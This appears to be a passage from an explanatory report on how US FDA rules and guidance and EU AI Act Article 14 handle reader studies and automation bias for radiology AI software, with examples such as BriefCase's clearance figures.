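| US regulation on software that helps diagnose cancer | Binding | Evidence that readers perform better with it |
| US regulation on detection software | Binding | The same, with a reader study "as applicable" |
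| FDA guidance on testing detection software (2022) | Advice | Representative readers and a suitable comparison, usually unaided reading |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support (2026) | Advice | Explains which software counts as a medical device under a binding law |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | A design that lets people oversee the AI and override it |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Advice | Full reporting of early live evaluations |

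American law already accepts much of the argument for testing with readers. Makers of diagnostic software for cancer must show that the software "improves reader performance in the intended use population", according to eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. The rule for detection software, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, requires the same result, but it lists reader studies as only one of several tests, alongside tests of the software alone and side-by-side comparisons. It is not obvious how testing the software alone could show that readers improve.

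Neither rule explicitly requires separate results for the cases on which the software was wrong. A product could therefore pass if it raised readers' average performance but caused them to miss some cancers they would have found without it. Both rules also concern performance when readers follow the instructions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues suggest radiologists should first read without AI and write down their impression. A maker could put this in its instructions and test the software that way, but radiologists in a busy clinic might skip the step, as some reportedly did with CAD.

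The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software describes many of the details of a good reader study, but makers do not have to follow it. It also does not cover diagnostic or triage software, or products that combine detection with diagnosis. Innolitics, a consultancy that reposts the guidance with comments in *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022), found that the agency's expectations still varied considerably in early 2024. The guidance also allows makers to compare a new product with one already on the market instead of with unaided readers, which proves little if the older product never helped readers.

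The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, confirms that software that analyses medical images is a medical device. Some other software falls outside that definition if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the FDA thinks they would not have enough time to do this for urgent decisions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley's commentary on the earlier version, notes that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The newer evidence from radiology would support that concern better.

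One example in the guidance that falls between these categories is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report summary and recommends a diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for this software as long as it does not analyse the image. A radiologist could still accept a wrong diagnosis from it, and no regulator would have asked for a reader study.

The FDA previously held that makers should gather evidence "in the intended use environment with the intended user", as Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon quote it. This wording probably comes from the agency's guidance on clinical evaluation of software. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the FDA withdrew that guidance on 6 January 2026. But the decision support guidance of 29 January still lists the international document on which the withdrawn guidance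 was based among existing policies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, and can disregard or override its output. The article does not require makers to measure whether users over-rely on their systems. Awareness may also be weak protection, since CAD harmed the performance even of British readers who said they mistrusted it. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2027 as the date these duties would start to apply to AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to August 2028.

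### What makers have tested

More than 1,100 radiology AI products now have FDA clearance, by Pesapane's count, but that number does not show how many the makers tested with readers. The testing is often narrow. Among the models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital, according to Works in Progress. Stogiannos and colleagues write that tests usually assess accuracy and often leave out safety and usability. In its response to Harrison.ai's petition, the RSNA said that prospective clinical trials of such products were still relatively rare.

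RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* gives the figures behind the clearance of BriefCase, triage software that flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung. On 619 X-rays, 139 of which showed the condition, the software had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%, and it sent a notification after 13.1 seconds on average. At that sensitivity, about eight of the 139 patients with a collapsed lung would have had no alert. The figures are useful for judging how well the software sorts a queue, but they do not show whether a radiologist who sees no alert will examine the X-ray less carefully.
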